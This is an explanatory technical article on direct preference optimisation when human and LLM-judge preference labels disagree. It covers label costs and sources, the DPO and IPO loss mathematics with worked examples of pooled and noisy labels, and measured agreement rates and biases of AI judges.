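# Preference optimisation when human and AI feedback disagree

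## Preference labels and direct preference optimisation

Preference optimisation is a stage in training a language model. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and, usually, to answer questions by imitating example answers. In this stage, the model learns from comparisons called preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, with a label marking the better one. Training moves the model towards answers like the preferred ones and away from answers like the others. At first people supplied all of these labels. Other language models now supply many of them, and their choices often differ from people's.

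Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) prints two answers to a question about how to sleep better. The short answer is one sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day and a quiet, dark bedroom. The long one has headings, a numbered list for tonight, a list of daily habits, a rule of thumb and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble lasts. Suppose that a person marks the short answer as better and an LLM judge (a language model prompted to compare or score answers) marks the long one. This disagreement is hypothetical, since Lambert prints the answers only to show a difference in format. But it is plausible, because Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, list a preference for longer answers among the known biases of LLM judges.

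The person may have had good reasons for their choice; perhaps it was two in the morning and they only wanted to read one sentence. But at this stage of training, the model learns what people want only through labels showing which of two answers was preferred. If the developer uses the judge's label instead of the person's, the model shifts towards headings and lists. One pair has little effect, but a few hundred thousand that lean the same way will change how the model answers everyone.

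### Where the labels come from

A company that wants human labels usually buys them. Lambert describes how the buyer and vendor sign a contract and agree on long instructions covering corner cases and priorities, after which the labels arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. A small contract costs about $500,000, and the buyer expects to throw away a good part of the early batches. The annotator typically sees a conversation with two candidate replies and marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while an eight-point scale has no tie. Anthropic used the eight-point version in its early work but reduced each mark to a plain choice before training, which discarded the strength of the preference. Ordinary users also supply labels, as when ChatGPT shows them two replies to choose between.

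Comparing answers carefully takes time. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that its annotators took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, just to choose between two answers, though the task made the choice hard.

To get an AI label, a developer prompts a model to judge answers. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a sample prompt containing a customer's request, two replies, and a note that a good reply is courteous, clear and concise. The judge then names the better reply. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the judge is given a written principle and picks the answer that fits it better. Other pipelines have the judge rate answers instead of comparing them. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the scores determine which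 answer is labelled better. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), the builders of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), collected answers from a pool of 22 models, had GPT-4o rate them, and used the top-rated answer as the chosen one.

A human label for a preference pair probably costs more than a hundred times as much as an AI label. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and an AI label from a frontier model costs less than one cent. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) measured both costs on a simpler task, classifying TikTok comments for hate speech, and found that a human label cost $0.083 and a GPT-5.2 label cost $0.001. The human labels cost so little because the comments were short. At the study's rate of £9 an hour, $0.083 pays for about 25 seconds of work. A seven-minute comparison of two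 answers would cost about $1.40 at the same rate, which is consistent with Lambert's estimate.

The choice between human and AI labels depends on more than price. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but have biases that recur throughout the data.

Reports on open models show fairly clearly that developers now use almost no human preference labels. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 trained its reasoning model on pairs from 200,000 prompts without anyone comparing the answers. The developers took the chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model's answer was better. For the family's Instruct model, they added pairs judged by an LLM. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks the Olmo 3 data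 down into 125,000 pairs made by the strong-against-weak rule, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. NVIDIA is an exception. According to Lambert, it combines human labels bought from Scale AI with LLM feedback in models such as Nemotron Nano 3.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) notes that most frontier developers don't disclose their preference pairs, and Lambert says the balance of human and AI labels in the latest closed models is unknown. He also reports that the industry regards human labels as a serious competitive advantage. This suggests that the large companies still buy them in quantity, though how much weight those labels carry relative to AI labels is unclear.

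Changing the source of preference labels can alter a model's behaviour in areas nobody was checking. *How Language Models Learn Taste* asked Olmo 3 7B to choose a sauce. The model picked pesto 5% of the time before post-training, 27% after imitating example answers, and 67% after preference optimisation. Ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. The researchers also searched the 260,000 preference pairs for the brands that the models had come to pick, and found the picked brand only three times in chosen answers and once in rejected ones, which left almost nothing to copy. Their search can't exclude subtler associations in the data, but training on other models' judgements seems to pass on tastes that no pair states.

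### From a label to a loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the method that Ai2 used for both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. It trains a model directly on labelled preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. In that model every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that answer A beats answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

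$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The sign $\succ$ means "beats", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred, which rises to 73% if its reward is one point higher and 88% if it is two points higher. Under this model, some labels will therefore go to the lower-reward answer, most often when the two rewards are close. The model has no term for who did the labelling, so if a person and a judge hold different standards, it still treats both sets of labels as if they came from the same reward function.

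The next ingredient is a statement of what training should achieve. Rafailov and colleagues kept the objective of earlier methods, which for each prompt is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from which DPO measures change (normally the model at the start of this stage). $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ means an average over the answers that the model in training produces. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The objective rewards good answers and penalises moving away from the reference model, and the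 positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probability for each answer, scales it up according to the answer's reward, and divides by $Z(x)$, the total over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this expression into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no other policy does better.

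Unfortunately nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big]$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can report. Now put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$ (where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights), in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and write $y_w$ for the answer that the label marks as better and $y_l$ for the other. Let $o_\theta=\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ be the odds of the marked answer over the other under the model in training, and $o_{\text{ref}}$ the same odds under the reference model.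 The reward difference becomes the margin:

$$m_\theta=\beta\,\big(\log o_\theta-\log o_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The margin is beta times how much more the trained model favours the marked answer over the other than the reference model does, in log-odds. The DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, is the average over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled pairs of minus the log of the probability that the model implies for each label:

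$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big]$$

Take the sleep pair with the judge's label, so that $y_w$ is the long answer. When training starts from the reference model, the margin is zero and the implied probability of the label is 50%. The margin has to reach 1 to raise that probability to 73%. With beta at 0.5, this requires the odds of the long answer over the short one to rise about sevenfold from where the reference model had them, and with beta at 0.1, about 22,000-fold. Such a large change is possible because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time, so small changes to each multiply into a large change overall. With a low beta, the same label can therefore move the model much further from the reference model.

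Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with a weight of $\sigma(-m_\theta)$. The weight is large when the model ranks the pair against the label and shrinks as the model's ranking moves towards the label's. Xia and colleagues write the label as a sign, $+1$ if the first answer is preferred and $-1$ if the second is, and multiply it by the margin of the first answer over the second. Replacing a human label with a contrary AI label therefore flips one sign and changes nothing else in the formula. If the data include both labels, they push the same margin in opposite directions.

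The older method first trains a separate reward model on preference pairs to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score well. DPO drops the reward model, so training requires less computation and is more stable. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that dropping it also makes DPO more sensitive to bad labels, because a reward model can reduce the effect of some of them.

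### Three kinds of conflict

"Human and AI labels disagree" can describe quite different situations, and they call for different remedies.

In the sleep example, a person and an AI judge label the same pair and choose different answers. Xia and colleagues deliberately collect both labels by running the AI judge on pairs that people have already labelled. A developer who does this can count the disagreements and read the pairs where they occur. But human labels are expensive, and every pair in the comparison needs one, so the set with both labels is usually much smaller than the AI-labelled data.

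Very often, however, no pair has two labels. People have labelled one collection, an AI judge has labelled another by a different standard, and the developer trains on pooled labels, treating both collections as one set. Djuhera and colleagues assembled such a mixture from five open datasets, including UltraFeedback, with scores from GPT-4, and HelpSteer, with averaged scores from people. For example, the human labels might favour brevity on questions about sleep while the AI labels favour length on questions about diet. No two labels contradict each other, so checking the data pair by pair won't reveal that the model is being trained towards both shorter and longer answers. The collections may also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers. Xia and colleagues explicitly allow human labels to come from an outside source with its own answer-writing model. If people preferred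 short answers more often in one collection, the short answers there may simply have been better.

People and judges can also disagree because they were given different instructions. If an annotator is told to favour brevity and a judge is given the four criteria of *ActiveUltraFeedback*, none of which concerns length, they may well disagree on the sleep pair even though both followed their instructions. This is no evidence that either judges badly, and rewriting one set of instructions might remove the disagreement.

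*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how its developers labelled data for reward models, comes close to ruling this out. The LLM judges received the human annotators' guideline, without the sentences about LLM usage, and up to eight labelled examples. For judges that couldn't browse, the developers also cut the sentences about web search, so some judges lacked a tool that the human guideline covers. Even a shared guideline may not be enough, since Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators, told to apply a given set of preferences, follow the instructions or their own values.

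## What DPO learns from contradictory labels

DPO treats human and AI labels the same, so what the model learns from a disagreement depends on how many labels favour each response.

### The best margin for a split vote

Suppose that a preference pair has many labels and that a share $q$ of them favours answer A. Write $m$ for the margin of A over B, so that the margin of B over A is $-m$. Each label for A adds $-\log\sigma(m)$ to the loss and each label for B adds $-\log\sigma(-m)$. The average loss on the pair is

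$$L(m)=-q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(m)-q$. It is negative while the implied probability of A is below $q$ and positive once it is above, so the loss is smallest where $\sigma(m)=q$, which gives

$$m^*=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives the same optimum, the margin at which the model's implied probability that A wins equals the share of labels that favour A. If 70% of the labels favour A, the best margin is 0.85. If one label favours A and one favours B, the best margin is zero, so the odds between the two answers stay the same as in the reference model.

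Beta doesn't appear in the formula for the best margin. Changing beta alters how far the odds move, but not which answer gains.

When the labels come from two sources, $q$ is the average of their shares, weighted by the number of labels from each:

$$q=\frac{n_H\,q_H+n_{AI}\,q_{AI}}{n_H+n_{AI}}$$

Here $n_H$ and $n_{AI}$ are the numbers of human and AI labels, and $q_H$ and $q_{AI}$ are the shares of each that favour A. This average doesn't measure which source is better. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* points out that treating all annotators as having the same preferences skews a model towards the majority. When AI labels outnumber human ones, this skew favours the AI judge's preferences.

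The share also doesn't show what kind of disagreement produced it. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the true preference probability as an average over the people a developer might ask. A 70% share could then mean that everyone leans slightly towards A, or that seven people in ten always choose A and the other three always choose B. DPO's best margin is 0.85 in both cases.

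### A thousand human labels against nine thousand AI labels

If 70% of 1,000 human labels and 30% of 9,000 AI labels favour A, then A gets 700 human labels and 2,700 AI labels, a pooled share of 3,400 out of 10,000, or 0.34. The best margin is $\ln(0.34/0.66)=-0.66$, so the model learns to prefer B. Dividing a margin by beta and taking the exponential gives the change in odds. The results below use a beta of 0.1.

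| Labels used | Share for A | Best margin | Odds of A over B, compared with the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human | 0.70 | +0.85 | about 4,800 times higher |
| 9,000 AI | 0.30 | −0.85 | about 4,800 times lower |
| All 10,000, pooled | 0.34 | −0.66 | about 760 times lower |

Adding the human labels to the AI labels changes the margin only from −0.85 to −0.66. This calculation supports Xia and colleagues' warning that mixing a few human comparisons into a large AI-labelled set does not, in general, correct the judge's biases.

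The developer could give human labels more weight. Qu and colleagues show that if labels for A carry one weight and labels for B another, the best margin moves by the log of the ratio between the two. If each human label in the example counts nine times, the average weight of a label for A is 1.94 times that of a label for B. The log of 1.94 is 0.66, which brings the margin to exactly zero. A wins only if human labels count more than nine times. The developer has to choose this number, because DPO can't infer from the labels how much more a person's judgement is worth.

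A perfectly consistent AI judge would outweigh the human labels even more. If all 9,000 AI labels had favoured B, the pooled share for A would have been 0.07 and the margin −2.59. An AI judge may well choose the same answer every time it is given the same pair, while people's choices vary. DPO treats this consistency as strong preference, so the judge gains influence even when it is consistently wrong.

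The example makes more sense as 10,000 pairs of the same kind, with A as the short answer and B as the long one, because no developer buys 10,000 labels for a single pair. This reading assumes that the model treats all the pairs alike.

A model that "learns B" may still prefer A, because the margin measures a change from the reference model. If the reference model's odds were 1,000 to 1 for A, dividing them by 760 would still leave A slightly ahead. The same thing can happen when the label is right. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that when the reference model disfavours the marked answer, DPO can reach a low loss while the trained model still prefers the other one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that a loss of this kind controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Both answers could therefore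 become less likely, with the lost probability going to a third answer that nobody compared.

### When every label agrees

If all the labels favour A, then $q=1$ and the formula has no finite value. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, which keeps falling as the margin grows. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the optimal policy then gives B a probability of zero, however strongly the developer tries to keep the model near the reference model. They add that a few labels can easily agree by chance. If each label has an 80% chance of favouring A, three labels will all favour A about half the time.

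Most preference pairs have only one label, which can't show disagreement. If the true preference for A over B is 80%, that label will still favour B one time in five, and the best margin for that pair alone would then be infinite in B's favour. In practice, developers stop training long before any margin becomes infinite, and changing the margin on one pair also changes it on others. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the older method had another safeguard because its reward model never fully fits such labels, which keeps the final model closer to the reference model.

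They propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives each label a finite target. Write $h$ for the change in log-odds in favour of the marked answer, which is the DPO margin before multiplying by beta. The IPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\tau$ plays the role of beta. The squared term grows whether $h$ falls short of the target or overshoots it. At $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, so unanimous labels multiply the odds of the marked answer by about 148 and no more.

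Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO in about the simplest case possible, which isolates the difference between them. They trained a policy with three possible answers, using one label for each of the three pairs. The first answer beat both others, and the second beat the third. After 18,000 steps, DPO had moved all the probability to the first answer at every setting of $\tau$ they tried. IPO kept some probability on the others when $\tau$ was large.

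IPO doesn't settle which source to trust. A label for B sets a target of $-1/(2\tau)$ for A, and the squared loss over a mixed set is smallest at the average of the targets:

$$h^*=\frac{2q-1}{2\tau}$$

With the pooled labels of the example and $\tau=0.1$, $h^*$ is −1.6, which makes the odds of A about five times lower than under the reference model. Human labels alone would make them about seven times higher. These shifts are far smaller than DPO's, but the pooled labels still move the model towards B. A finite target can also be too small to correct the reference model's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can reach zero IPO loss and still rank a pair the wrong way round. At $\tau=0.1$ this happens when the reference model's odds against the answer marked as preferred are worse than 148 to 1.

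IPO's finite target does not guarantee a better model when labels are wrong. Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on summaries of Reddit posts after reversing 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random. GPT-5.1 then compared the IPO model's summaries with those of a plain DPO model on 800 prompts. With 20% of the labels reversed, IPO won 10% of the comparisons and lost about 52%, with the rest tied. It also lost more often than it won at the other two rates, and at all three rates on a set of dialogues. Each model trained for a single pass over the data, which may have been too little for DPO's margins to grow excessively, and a target set too low could have held IPO back. The result also depends on the judgements of another LLM. Even with these caveats, it counts against IPO, whose main selling point is resistance to bad labels.

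### Random error shrinks the margin, patterned error can reverse it

Some labels are plain mistakes. Suppose that each label has the same chance $e$ of pointing to the wrong answer, whatever the pair contains. This is random error with a flip rate of $e$, the model that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use. If a share $q$ of the labels would favour A without mistakes, A keeps $q(1-e)$ of the votes and gains $(1-q)e$ that should have gone to B. The observed share is

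$$q'=q(1-e)+(1-q)e=q(1-2e)+e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $q'-\tfrac12=(1-2e)(q-\tfrac12)$. Random error therefore moves the share towards one half, but the margin keeps its sign as long as $e$ is below one half. With $q=0.9$ and $e=0.3$, the share falls to 0.66 and the best margin falls from 2.20 to 0.66. The model still learns to prefer A, but much less strongly. At a beta of 0.1, the odds of A rise about 760-fold, compared with about 3.5 billion-fold with clean labels.

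| Share for A without mistakes | Best margin | Share with 30% flips | Best margin with 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 1.00 | no finite value | 0.70 | 0.85 |

DPO loses most where people agree most. A flip rate of 30% caps every best margin at $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$, so a pair on which everyone agrees ends up with little more than one on which 90% do. (IPO shrinks every preference by the same factor, $1-2e$, because its best value is linear in the share.)

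More labels help against random error because the labels are still right on average, but the trained model can still be noticeably worse. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for a policy trained with a loss that corrects for flips. The bound is proportional to $1/(1-2e)$ and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. At a flip rate of $e=0.3$, the first factor is 2.5, so the same guarantee takes about six times as many labels as it would with no flips. Uncorrected DPO copes with some noise, but in their experiments its performance drops significantly at high flip rates. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, likewise found that DPO's quality falls steadily as the share of reversed labels grows.

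Patterned error recurs on a recognisable kind of pair, and it can do more damage at the same flip rate. Let A be the shorter answer. Write $e_A$ for the chance that a label which should favour A goes to B, and $e_B$ for the chance of the opposite mistake. Qu and colleagues give the general formula, in which both rates may vary from pair to pair:

$$q'=(1-e_A)\,q+e_B\,(1-q)$$

The overall flip rate alone is a poor predictor of what the model will learn. A judge that prefers longer answers might reverse 80% of the labels that should favour the shorter answer but only 5% of those that should favour the longer one. If 20% of all labels should favour the shorter answer, the overall flip rate is 20%. On a pair where the shorter answer should get 90% of the labels, it gets only 18.5%, and the best margin falls from +2.20 to −1.48. Random errors at the same overall rate would leave it with 74% of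 the labels and a best margin of +1.05.

One-sided mistakes can reverse a preference well before they reach half of the labels. If the judge never errs in favour of the shorter answer, the margin changes sign once $e_A$ exceeds $1-1/(2q)$. This threshold is 44% when people favour the shorter answer nine to one, but only 17% when they favour it six to four, so close preferences reverse first. Adding more labels from the same judge only makes the reversed margin more certain.

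Whether some biases are patterned or random depends on how the developer collects the labels. Xia and colleagues note that LLM judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first. If the developer shuffles the order, each answer comes first half the time and the bias acts as random error, pulling the share of labels favouring each answer towards one half. If the stronger model's answer always comes first, the bias is patterned. Shuffling doesn't remove a bias towards longer answers, because changing an answer's position doesn't change its length.

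### Wrong labels gain influence during training

The formulas so far describe where training would end, at the minimum of the loss. During training, each label's influence depends on its weight in the gradient, $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is now the margin in favour of the answer the label marks as better. A label therefore has the most influence when the model ranks the two answers the other way. Rafailov and colleagues describe the weight as higher when the model's reward estimate is wrong, which assumes that the label is right. If the label is wrong and the model has learned the correct ranking, the label still gets the high weight.

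Suppose 10% of the labels on many similar pairs are wrong, and the model starts from the reference model. Every margin is then zero, so every label has a weight of one half and the wrong labels supply 10% of the total pull. As the model learns from the majority, the correct labels lose weight and the wrong ones gain it. At a margin of 2.20 towards the better answer, a correct label has a weight of 0.1 and a wrong one 0.9. There are nine times as many correct labels, but each has a ninth of the weight, so the two sides balance. This margin is the optimum given by the formula, $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.20$.

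Training can go past that point when the model learns to tell individual pairs apart. Contradictory labels then no longer limit the margins on correctly labelled pairs, which keep growing. If every margin has reached 3 before the model begins to memorise the exceptions, the wrong labels supply about 70% of the total gradient weight, though they are only a tenth of the data. Continued training then mostly teaches the model the mistakes, which is one way over-optimisation happens.

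Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight can make a language model degenerate. Qu and colleagues tested a milder change, multiplying each label's loss by $\sigma(m)$ so that labels the model disagrees with count for less. On both summaries and dialogues, with 20% to 40% of labels reversed at random, this version beat plain DPO more often than it lost. That fits the idea that DPO gives wrong labels too much influence.

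A label that contradicts the model doesn't prove that the label is wrong. Luo and colleagues calculate how well someone who knows the true margin, but has only one label per pair, could detect a reversed label. If reversed and unreversed labels are equally likely beforehand, the best possible test errs with probability $1/(1+e^{|m|})$, which is 34% at a margin of 0.66. Honest people choose the less-preferred response that often on such a pair, and those labels look the same as mistakes.

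### How a conflict spreads to other pairs

The analysis so far has treated the margin of each pair, or each group of similar pairs, as independent of the others. But a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. If training on a judge's label raises the probability of a long answer about sleep, the same weight changes also affect answers about tax.

A simplified policy makes this easier to follow. Chowdhury and colleagues analyse one in which the log-probability of an answer is, up to a constant for each prompt, a weighted sum of its features. Length might be one feature and accuracy another. Let $d_i$ be the list of differences between the features of the marked answer and those of the other answer in pair $i$. One training step of size $\eta$ on pair $i$ then changes the margin on any other pair $j$ by

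$$\Delta m_j=\eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-m_i)\;d_i\cdot d_j$$

The dot product $d_i\cdot d_j$ multiplies the two lists of differences feature by feature and adds up the results. It is positive when the pairs differ in similar ways. Suppose the judge prefers a sleep answer that is three units longer than the other and equally accurate, so $d_i=(3,0)$. On a mortgage question that nobody has labelled, one answer is also three units longer but contains a wrong interest rate, so $d_j=(3,-1)$. The dot product is 9, so the label on the sleep pair makes the wrong mortgage answer more likely. Only labels that reward accuracy can counteract this, if there are enough of them.

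The same thing happens when a developer pools separate collections. Suppose people label 1,000 sleep pairs and favour the shorter answer 70% of the time, while a judge labels 9,000 diet pairs and favours the longer answer 70% of the time. If length is the only feature and every pair has the same gap in length, every pair gets the same margin. As in the earlier calculation, 34% of the labels favour the shorter answer and the margin is −0.66. The policy loses the people's preference for short answers even on sleep questions, where people supplied every label. A model with a separate length feature for each topic could satisfy both groups. A real language model can presumably learn some of these distinctions, and its features also change during training, so the simplified policy is only a rough guide to how far a preference will spread.

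IPO spreads preferences through shared features too. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that, for this kind of policy, IPO becomes ordinary linear regression on the feature differences. As in any regression, if two features nearly always occur together in the data, the labels can't show which one people wanted. This may help explain why Xia and colleagues warn that a few human labels can even reinforce a judge's bias. Adding votes for A on a single pair can only raise A's share on that pair, but the votes also affect other pairs through shared features. For example, if people label pairs in which the longer answer is usually better because it is more thorough, their correct labels also add to the model's preference for length.

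## How often human and AI labels disagree, and how to tell which is right

In most recent studies, an LLM judge chooses the same answer as people on 70% to 87% of pairs. A developer who collects both labels can expect them to conflict on roughly one pair in five, and more often on questions of taste.

### Agreement by kind of task

Human and AI labels usually agree on about 80% of comparisons, a rate that has hardly changed in two years. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), people and Google's PaLM 2-L compared pairs of plans for everyday goals such as seeing a movie. PaLM 2-L had written one plan in each pair and GPT-3.5 the other. The people and PaLM 2-L chose the same plan in 700 of 861 pairs (81.3%). Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, a set of general questions with 2,391 expert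 comparisons. Excluding ties, agreement with the experts ranged from 79% for GPT-5.4-mini to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer judges hardly improved on Llama 3.3 70B, a December 2024 model that reached 84%.

There may be little room left to raise agreement between human and AI labels, because people also disagree with each other. *MindTailor* (2026) cites the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, which found that people agreed with each other about 81% of the time when ties were excluded. When ties counted as a third label, they agreed about 63% of the time. An agreement rate therefore means little unless the report also states how ties were handled.

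Many studies also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. It is 0 when two sources agree as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs but had a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues conclude from gaps like this that raw agreement overstates how well judges discriminate. But with two equally common labels, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the gap probably comes from ties, which are excluded from the percentage but apparently included in kappa.

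Other studies cover narrower tasks. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked people and an AI judge whether a reply broke a written rule. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared replies in conversations about dementia care, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared the outputs of AI research assistants, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compared arguments for persuasiveness. *JudgeProfile* (2026) mostly used everyday questions on which the better answer is contested.

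| Task | Source | Judge with people | People with each other | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying a written rule | *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% | 88.9% | 180 and 90 comparisons |
| General questions, no ties | Norman and colleagues | 79–85% | about 81% (2023) | 2,391 pairs |
| Dementia care | *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 81.3%, with the majority | – | 400 pairs |
| Research outputs | *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* | 75.3%, with the majority of three experts | – | 100 samples |
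| Persuasiveness | *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 72.0%, with the majority | 56.0% | 288 participants |
| Mostly contested questions | *JudgeProfile* | 59%, majority with majority | – | 22 cases |

Some of these samples are small. In a sample of 100, a rate of 75% has a margin of error of about eight points, which is far too wide to separate GPT-5-Thinking, which scored 75.3% on research outputs, from Gemini 2.5 Pro at 73.9%.

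On persuasiveness, the judge agreed with the majority vote 72% of the time, while participants sided with the majority 65% of the time on average. This is a fairer comparison than setting the judge's 72% against the 56% agreement between one person and another. A majority vote is easier to match than one person's choice because individual quirks partly cancel out.

Agreement can be far lower than the table shows. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tested 144 combinations of judge, prompt and criterion on pairs of replies to hateful posts. The highest kappa was 0.245, for coherence. No judge scored above 0.035 for suitability when both replies answered the same post.

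High agreement with a dataset's labels may only mean that one model agrees with another. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, had models relabel three public datasets. Qwen 3 14B matched 90% of the labels in Nectar and 71% in UltraFeedback, both of which were labelled by AI models. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human comparisons, it matched 47%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. People agree with each other on only about 63% of HH-RLHF, which limits how high any labeller could score. The dataset also mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, and a single set of instructions may have suited only some of the pairs.

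On matters of taste, people and LLM judges can agree on how two answers differ and still prefer different ones. In *JudgeProfile*, the majority verdict of the people matched that of the LLM judges on 54 of 55 comparisons of particular attributes, but on only 13 of 22 overall preferences. On a question about leftover bananas, the people agreed completely about the attributes, but their agreement on which answer was better was 0.40, the score when six people split three to three. The sleep example could easily be such a case. A person and an LLM judge might both rate the long answer as more thorough and the short one as quicker to read, but weigh those qualities differently.

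### Patterned errors of LLM judges

Part of the disagreement is random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time at a temperature of 1, where a model's output varies from run to run. Different judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time, and *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found a similar rate, 78%, on subjective comparisons. Asking a judge the same question repeatedly averages out its random errors but not its systematic ones.

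A preference for one position is the easiest patterned error to measure, because the developer only has to swap the answers and ask again. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for one position was from one half. The result ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge that ignores order chooses each position half the time across the two runs, so a value of 0.192 means that, leaving ties aside, the order decided the verdict on at least 38% of pairs.

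Newer judges aren't always less biased by answer order. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, against 0.045 for GPT-4o. Consistent judges can also be biased. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125) both had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, so they repeated their biased verdicts almost perfectly. The measure can understate the bias, because the effects cancel if a judge switches to the first answer on some pairs and to the second on others. Counting every verdict that changes with the order avoids this, and earlier studies that did so found changes on 25% to 50% of pairs.

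The evidence on whether AI judges favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, practically zero, which is surprising because researchers often list length among the known biases. But they used only one set of judging instructions, and the correlation doesn't control for quality. If the longer answers were often worse, a judge that favours length could still show no correlation. A more convincing test would be to pad an answer with words that add nothing and see whether the verdict changes. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle both images and text, found them more vulnerable to length than to order, and some strongly favoured the longer answer. Developers should probably test their particular judge and prompt instead of assuming that the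 bias is present or absent.

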